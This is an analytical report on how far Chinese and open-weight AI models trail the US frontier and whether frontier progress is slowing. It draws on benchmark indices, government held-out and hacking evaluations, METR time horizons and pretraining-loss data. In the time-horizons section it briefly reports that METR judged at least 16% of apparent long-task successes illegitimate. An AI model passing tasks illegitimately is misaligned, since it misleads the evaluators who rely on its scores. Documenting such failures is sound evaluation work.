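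One advantage of the ECI is that new tests disturb old comparisons less. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.9 points and GPT-5.2 gained 1.7 between Epoch's December 2025 and May 2026 tables because Epoch had refitted everything, but the gap between the two models stayed at slightly over seven points.

### The lag on Artificial Analysis' tests

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from Artificial Analysis' index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that set a new record among open models, and measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the latest model in the series, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. All models, old and new, were scored on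 version 4.1 of the index, so changes in the tests cannot produce the trend.

The starting point exaggerates how much the gap has fallen. Version 4.1 consists of tests chosen to be hard for 2026 models, and yaroslavvb warns that early models score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable. On the ECI, which includes many older and easier tests, DeepSeek V3 was only about three and a half months behind o1-preview, the first US model to score higher. The peak of almost ten months may therefore reflect V3's weakness at agent tasks, which few people were testing in 2024, more than DeepSeek's overall lag.

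In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) studies a period that starts later and finds a smaller fall in the gap. Raschka counted the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and the release of an open-weight model with that score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
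| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lags for the three Chinese flagships fall from 130 days to 64. That is a small sample, but the direction matches yaroslavvb's series. Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was almost six months behind, so publishing weights does not by itself bring a lab close to the frontier. The short lags therefore reflect something specific to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

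Raschka's rule makes K3.1 Pro seem to have arrived later than it did. Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October, twelve days before publishing the weights, so customers could use it 52 days after the matching US model, Claude Fable 5.1. Measured to 3 December, 29 days after the weights came out, the lag was 93 days.

Raschka's scores come from the Progress Index rather than the weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests. The ECI uses the same kind of statistics, yet K3 is about three months behind on the Progress Index and about five on the ECI. Raschka counts from a later date, which if anything narrows the difference. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis emphasises agents, coding and office work, and Epoch includes more mathematics, puzzles and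 factual knowledge.

### Kimi K3 on both indices

scaling01's study of K3 is the most detailed comparison of the two indices on a single model. On Artificial Analysis' index K3 scored 57. Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, had come out 49 days before it, and Fable 5, with 60, had come out 37 days before. Those dates are the basis for scaling01's lag of about one and a half months.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. One method converted K3's Artificial Analysis score to an ECI score, using models that had scores on both indices. A straight line fitted these poorly because the Artificial Analysis scale has a maximum and the ECI scale doesn't. Applying the logit to the Artificial Analysis scores reduced the average error by 37% and gave K3 an ECI of 158.3 (80% interval: 154.5 to 162.0). scaling01 also ran the ECI calculation on the first test results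 from Epoch and Moonshot, which gave 155.5 (90% interval: 153.9 to 158.2).

scaling01 adopted the lower figure. It places K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines were 6.1 months apart, against 2.9 on Artificial Analysis' index. K3 thus did somewhat worse on Epoch's tests than its Artificial Analysis score would suggest. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A shortfall of three points is within the error of the conversion, so K3's score alone is weak evidence that Moonshot had concentrated on the kinds of task that Artificial Analysis favours.

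Each lab's measured pace also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis' index, OpenAI and Anthropic followed almost the same path, Google was already behind the Chinese labs, and Moonshot's trend would cross Anthropic's in February 2027. The order is different on the ECI.

| Lab | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, including Claude Mythos Preview | 25.0 |
| Anthropic, excluding Claude Mythos Preview | 18.1 |
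| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

Z.ai and Moonshot were improving about as fast as OpenAI. The US trend is rising faster than the Chinese one mainly because of Anthropic, and more than a quarter of Anthropic's pace depends on one restricted model, Mythos Preview. That model has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated it at 161 (interval 158 to 166) by converting its score on Anthropic's version of the index. Leaving the model out lowers Anthropic's pace but still gives no date at which Chinese models would catch up.

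scaling01 also forecast when Chinese labs would reach Mythos Preview's score. The lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Anthropic announced the model, with intervals running from about six and a half to twelve and a half months. The line for China as a whole takes eleven months. Later data suggest that this may have been too pessimistic. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index when it came out in the autumn, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would be a better test, since Chinese models do relatively well on Artificial Analysis' tasks.

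On Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been gaining faster than US labs since sometime between August and October 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai were still gaining faster after scaling01 used a logit transform to correct for the index's ceiling.

The logit conversion in that check hardly changes the comparison because the best scores on the index were around 60, where a bounded scale is close to its most sensitive. One unit of ability corresponds to 25 points at a score of 50 and 24 points at 60. The check does not rule out a ceiling within the component tests, which could matter and which a correction to the average cannot remove. At the time, the index still included GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis dropped two months later. Converting the scores on each component test to abilities separately would settle whether such a ceiling affected the comparison.

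Chinese labs began gaining faster on Artificial Analysis' index in the same months that their ECI scores stood still. Their flagship models of late 2025 were probably better than their predecessors at agentic tasks and programming, but not much better at the mathematics and general knowledge that count for more in the ECI.

### What one release does to the point gap

Public debate mostly follows the point gap on Artificial Analysis' index, a gap that can double in days. The table gives the best US and Chinese open-weight scores at nine moments in 2026. The August row uses K3's July score.

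| Date | Index version | Best US model | Best Chinese open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 20 April | 4.0 | Three models, 57 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 3 |
| 23 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
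| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Kimi K3, 57 | 6 |
| 23 October | Before 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| Early December | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The gap was three points just after each of Moonshot's three releases between April and October 2026, so measurements taken only on those days would show no narrowing. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported had broken a three-way tie among US labs, and the gap doubled. It doubled again within three weeks of K3, when Anthropic's Opus 5 took the lead with a score of 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

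The field was also getting more crowded. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a score above 50 in July, up from two in early June. The newcomers included Meta and SpaceXAI as well as Moonshot.

Changes to the index move the gap as much as new models do. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on 30 April, GPT-5.5 led K2.6 by 6 points. Six weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1 of the index, which has harder agent tests, and the lead grew to 12 points, 55 to 43. K3's score has dropped from 57 at launch to 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*.

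Both effects contributed to the gap's rise from 3 points to 18 in the autumn. On the current version of the index, K3.1 Pro scores three points higher than K3, the previous best Chinese model. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 accounts for the whole 15-point increase if the revision took eight points off Opus 5.5, as it did off K3.1 Pro, but for only 7 points if it took nothing off Opus 5.5.

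Fable 5.2 had no effect on the time lag, because K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 both before and after its release.

### Which measures narrowed, and when

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, lag at release | December 2024 to June 2026 | 9.8 months to 3.4 months; starting point doubtful |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, lag when weights came out | January 2025 to November 2026 | 130 days to 64 days |
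| Artificial Analysis index, point gap | April to October 2026 | 3 points after each Moonshot release; 18 points by December, on a revised index |
| ECI, US against China, point gap | July to December 2025 | About 2 points to almost 9 |
| ECI, US against China, lag | December 2025 to July 2026 | About 8 months to about 5; within the margin of error |
| ECI, open against closed, average lag | 2023–2025 against early 2026 | 3.5 months to 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |

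The evidence best supports the claim that Chinese labs have roughly halved their lag behind the US frontier since early 2025 on tasks resembling office work and programming. On broader measures of ability, they were no closer in mid-2026 than at their best moments of 2024 and 2025, though they may have recovered some ground after a poor second half of 2025. Stanford's 2.7% figure is a single measurement of the gap in scores, so it cannot show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

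The halved lag is hard to reconcile with a plateau alone, which should shrink the point gap but leave the lag unchanged. It is compatible with faster development, with distillation, and with labs training for the kinds of test that Artificial Analysis publishes. Tests with questions the labs have never seen can help distinguish training for the tests from the other two explanations.

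## Government and held-out tests

Developers choose which scores to publish and can train on any test whose questions are public. Outside testers can pick their own tests, and held-out tests keep their questions secret. On such tests, Chinese models in 2026 were mostly six to ten months behind the US frontier, and four to seven months behind in hacking. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag is only two to three and a half months. There is less evidence on whether the lag has shrunk, and it conflicts. The UK government found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, but the lag on a group of private benchmarks grew.

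### Two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre. It is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards institute. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

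DeepSeek does not seem to have inflated its scores. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond, one of the tests DeepSeek had reported, and got the same result. The estimates differ because they come from different tests. CAISI used nine tests in five subjects, and two were held out. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and keeps private. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes.

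| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
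| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

In science and mathematics, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead, so CAISI's data support DeepSeek's claim in those subjects. It was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the hacking test and the two held-out tests. The hacking test is public, although DeepSeek had not reported a score on it, so secrecy alone does not explain why V4 Pro did worse on some tests than on others.

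CAISI combines the scores into one rating with a simple form of item response theory, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about 61% of those that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving. Each rating has a 28-point margin of error, so if the errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's. Opus 4.6, rated 999, had about three times V4 Pro's odds.

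### What PortBench adds to SWE-bench

Labs routinely report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software repairs. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench and 34 points behind on PortBench. A ceiling effect explains little of the difference between these gaps, because GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench and 4.5 times on PortBench. The PortBench odds are rough because the test gives partial credit.

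Some US models show much the same drop as DeepSeek's, which weakens the obvious explanation that DeepSeek trained for tests like SWE-bench and the skill did not carry over. The table combines scores from the V4 Pro report and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
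| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 |

GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scores almost the same as the two Chinese flagships on both SWE-bench and PortBench. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench but loses to it by 17 on PortBench. PortBench seems to separate models more widely than SWE-bench does, regardless of country. The Chinese models' drop from SWE-bench to PortBench is evidence that SWE-bench makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, but it does not show that their developers trained for SWE-bench more than US labs did.

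A comparison with GPT-5 is better evidence of uneven skills, because CAISI judged GPT-5 and V4 Pro to be about equal overall. In 2025, CAISI tested GPT-5 on four of the public tests it later gave V4 Pro. V4 Pro scored higher on all four, by 11 points on SWE-bench and by 3 to 5 points on GPQA Diamond and two mathematics sets. It must therefore have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests to be rated about equal overall. The exact differences are uncertain because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations.

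### From eight months to six

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI changed its tests, so the fall from eight months to six may not reflect progress. The July report covers hacking, software, science and mathematics but omits abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven tests in software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, scoring 39% on the CTF-Archive test against V4 Pro's 32%.

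In an earlier evaluation, from late 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking test on which GPT-5 scored 74%. On one of the two mathematics sets, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92%. The uneven profile was therefore already present in 2025, and the small gain over V3.1 is consistent with the standstill that Epoch AI's index shows for Chinese models in the same months.

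CAISI does not appear to have published an overall rating for any Chinese model newer than GLM-5.2. Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3 when NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. The only later evaluation, which CAISI carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only K3's hacking ability. CAISI's overall ratings therefore leave out K3 and K3.1 Pro, the two models that came closest to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index.

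### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI is part of a government that wants US companies to lead. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick's department oversees CAISI, so one can reasonably ask whether CAISI's choices favour US models.

V4 Pro's rating depends heavily on the choice of subjects. Abstract reasoning and hacking each counted for a fifth of the rating, although each consisted of a single test. A simple average of the five subject scores puts V4 Pro about 8 points behind Opus 4.6. Without those two subjects, it is about 2 points behind, which is close to what DeepSeek claimed. The eight-month figure would be of little use to a buyer who wants a model for scientific questions.

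CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not select them by their results. That would rule out dropping tests on which DeepSeek happened to do well. It gives less assurance that the choice of subjects was neutral, because the December 2025 evaluation had already found Chinese models behind in hacking.

Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. CAISI has described the task briefly and promised a fuller account, but publishing the questions would let developers train on them. In July, CAISI tested the US models' abilities with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it compares Chinese models with versions of US models that the public cannot use.

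CAISI was careful to be fair on other points. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and the UK institute reached the same conclusion using its own set of short tasks.

### Hacking as a series over time

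The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023, which makes it the best government source on how the lag has changed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. AISI chose these from its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. Each model had five attempts at every task.

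GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests. The detailed 2025 results are not public, but AISI chose the tasks, so the narrower gap is hard to attribute to tests that flatter open-weight models. AISI says its setup probably understates these models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

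The lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model must complete a long sequence of steps on its own. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

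Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the difference as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious, saying its results cannot show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

Kimi K3 came out shortly afterwards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the leading US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top US models averaged 76.2%. On a simulated network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the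 best US models. K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven.

The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but CAISI's other results suggest three to five. K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with a US model from February. It was behind GPT-5.5, which was released in April and had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. The estimate is rough because it depends on one benchmark, and GLM-5.2's score differed by about 3 points between the two reports.

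The gap of 44 percentage points amounted to a lag of only a few months because US models had improved so quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, scored 57% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier tests. In hacking, the Chinese models were falling further behind in points while staying within months of the frontier. If US progress had plateaued, the gap in points would have shrunk while the lag in months grew.

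By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that it was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, 162 for GPT-5.5 in April and 171 for the leaders in October. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Lee and Barry's estimate came a week before the release of K3.1 Pro.

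GLM-5.3 was itself a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's score for writing attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's attack-code ability"). A Chinese lab can evidently improve very quickly and still be half a year behind if US labs are improving quickly too.

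The newest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, about four months before K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on the easiest network and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close to succeeding. There were too few attempts to tell the two models apart. Neither could complete the hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed.

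AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July. Its series therefore shows the gap narrowing once, between 2025 and the first half of 2026, with no clear change after that.

Training for published benchmarks probably did not cause that fall, since Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 and Moonshot reported none for K3. But hacking relies heavily on programming, so some of the improvement may be a by-product of training for coding tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weak hacking scores with accusations of distillation, though GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

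### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 analysis looked beyond hacking to compare models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first crossing by a closed model and the first by an open-weight model. For example, where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model, the analysis recorded a lag of 4.3 months, dated to January 2025.

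The lag was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. It was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since then on both kinds of benchmark. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models makes little difference after July 2024.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds a similar lag on a test Epoch designed, with open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, on which the leading closed models did best. Each model had only one attempt per task.

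The analysts who compared models on 17 benchmarks think open-weight developers are failing to filter test questions out of their training data, training to do well on the tests, or both. They suspect the lag on real work is even longer, because private benchmarks also use the kinds of task that labs like to train on.

Several other things could lengthen the lag on private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and hosting faults can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath. Closed labs may also have seen the ARC-AGI questions that testers sent to their models, which would raise those models' scores. The private and public tests also differ in subject. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of secrecy. The four-month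 difference is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of what training for public tests contributes.

### Test training and the speed of catching up

A constant amount of training for tests makes followers look closer than they are, but it does not make them appear to catch up. Suppose that such training takes b months off the lag on public tests:

lag on public tests = lag in ability − b

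If the lag in ability stays the same, the public lag shrinks only when b grows. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, the lag fell by 66 days, about two months, between R1 and K3.1 Pro. A two-month increase in b would be enough to explain the whole fall, and is well within the four-month difference between public and private benchmarks.

The 17 benchmarks give little sign that b has grown, since the public and private lags followed much the same trend. But both lags tended to grow, so these benchmarks do not show the narrowing this report seeks to explain. Artificial Analysis found that narrowing mainly on programming and agent tasks, while the private benchmarks lean more toward reasoning and mathematics.

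PortBench is a closer match for those tasks. The best Chinese score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 44 with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 51 with GLM-5.2, but on PortBench V4 Pro scored 44% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. This result would be expected if Z.ai's gain came largely from training for the sort of task in the index. However, PortBench's sampling error is large enough that a real improvement of ten points could have gone undetected. PortBench scores for K3 and K3.1 Pro would be a much better test because they would cover a longer period and a larger rise on the index.

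Even if the lag in ability has only held steady, Chinese labs have improved as fast as US labs did some months earlier. Held-out tests can measure that pace, but not how much of it comes from Chinese labs' own research and how much from following US work.

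## Whether progress at the US frontier has slowed

If easy gains are running out, the leading US models should be improving more slowly than before. On the main measures, they have improved at least as fast since late 2024 as they did earlier. The best evidence for a plateau is that pretraining nearly stalled at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, but other methods kept capability rising in those years, and pretraining has since recovered.

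### The pace on Epoch AI's index

The ECI has no maximum score, so it suits this question better than a percentage does. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the record-setting models that answer without reasoning first. The non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

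An earlier fit by Epoch AI, using data from December 2021 onward, dated the speed-up to April 2024, before any reasoning model existed. In that fit, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The date of the speed-up is therefore uncertain, but neither fit shows a slowdown.

A single line through two years of data could hide a recent slowdown, so the rates before and after GPT-5 are worth comparing. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose from 136.6 to 150.0, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year.

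Progress was less even over shorter periods. The record rose at only 9.5 points a year between December 2024 and October 2025, then at 18 points a year until June 2026. No model in the September data had beaten Fable 5, which was then twelve weeks old. The record had twice stood for longer, more than three months each time, between September 2024 and March 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, one straight line fitted best, which indicates a steady pace rather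 than a slowdown.

Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

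That estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One unusually large training run can also speed up a lab's progress temporarily, as Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

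Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the public chart and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. On that reading, Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than METR estimates.

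### Time horizons and mathematics

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates a model's time horizon by running it six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes experts. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

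METR (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158). That is about sevenfold growth a year. The doubling time has shortened by about 40%, whereas a plateau should have lengthened it.

The series is much less informative about the rest of 2026. METR added its last model in May and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate. *AI R&D-relevant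 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, describes progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend, predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027 because labs cannot keep multiplying the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning. That share began small, so labs could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Raising it from 1% to 50% gives a fifty-fold increase on top of the growth in a lab's whole budget, but a lab can do this only once. The ECI had not shown such a slowdown by June 2026, and METR's task suite could not have detected one in the second half of the year.

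Epoch AI's mathematics index is one of the three measures on which progress sped up. Its questions range from competition problems to FrontierMath. The index estimates the difficulty of each question separately, so it can still show progress on hard questions after models have mastered the easy ones.

### How pretraining stalled and recovered

A real period of slow progress supports the plateau explanation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and held the ECI record for almost a year, a record run according to Mantell and Stewart. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which answers without reasoning first. It scored 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 that April, about the same as DeepSeek V3 had the previous December. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years,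 according to another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

Labs rarely publish how well their models do at pretraining's own task, predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's figures in November. The measure is loss, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each fragment of a text, take the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Then

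loss = average of −ln(probability)

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, e^(−loss).

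| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 40% |
| First models to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Loss barely changed in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, so it is fair to say that OpenAI's pretraining plateaued in that period, but its models still became more capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1, although the two models had the same loss. The improvement came after pretraining, when OpenAI trained o1 to reason.

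The stall then ended. A METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In December, Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. Each lab tests on its own code, so their losses are not comparable, but both are still improving.

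gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, with two years of delayed research arriving at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the new pace will not last. But even if the whole improvement since GPT-4 is spread evenly over the years to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the rate during the stall.

The sevenfold change does not imply a sevenfold change in capability, since the ECI shows no similar break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss would not capture that difference because it measures how well a model predicts one fragment of text at a time.

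### Diminishing returns in a scaling law

The theoretical case for a plateau rests on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common form is a power law:

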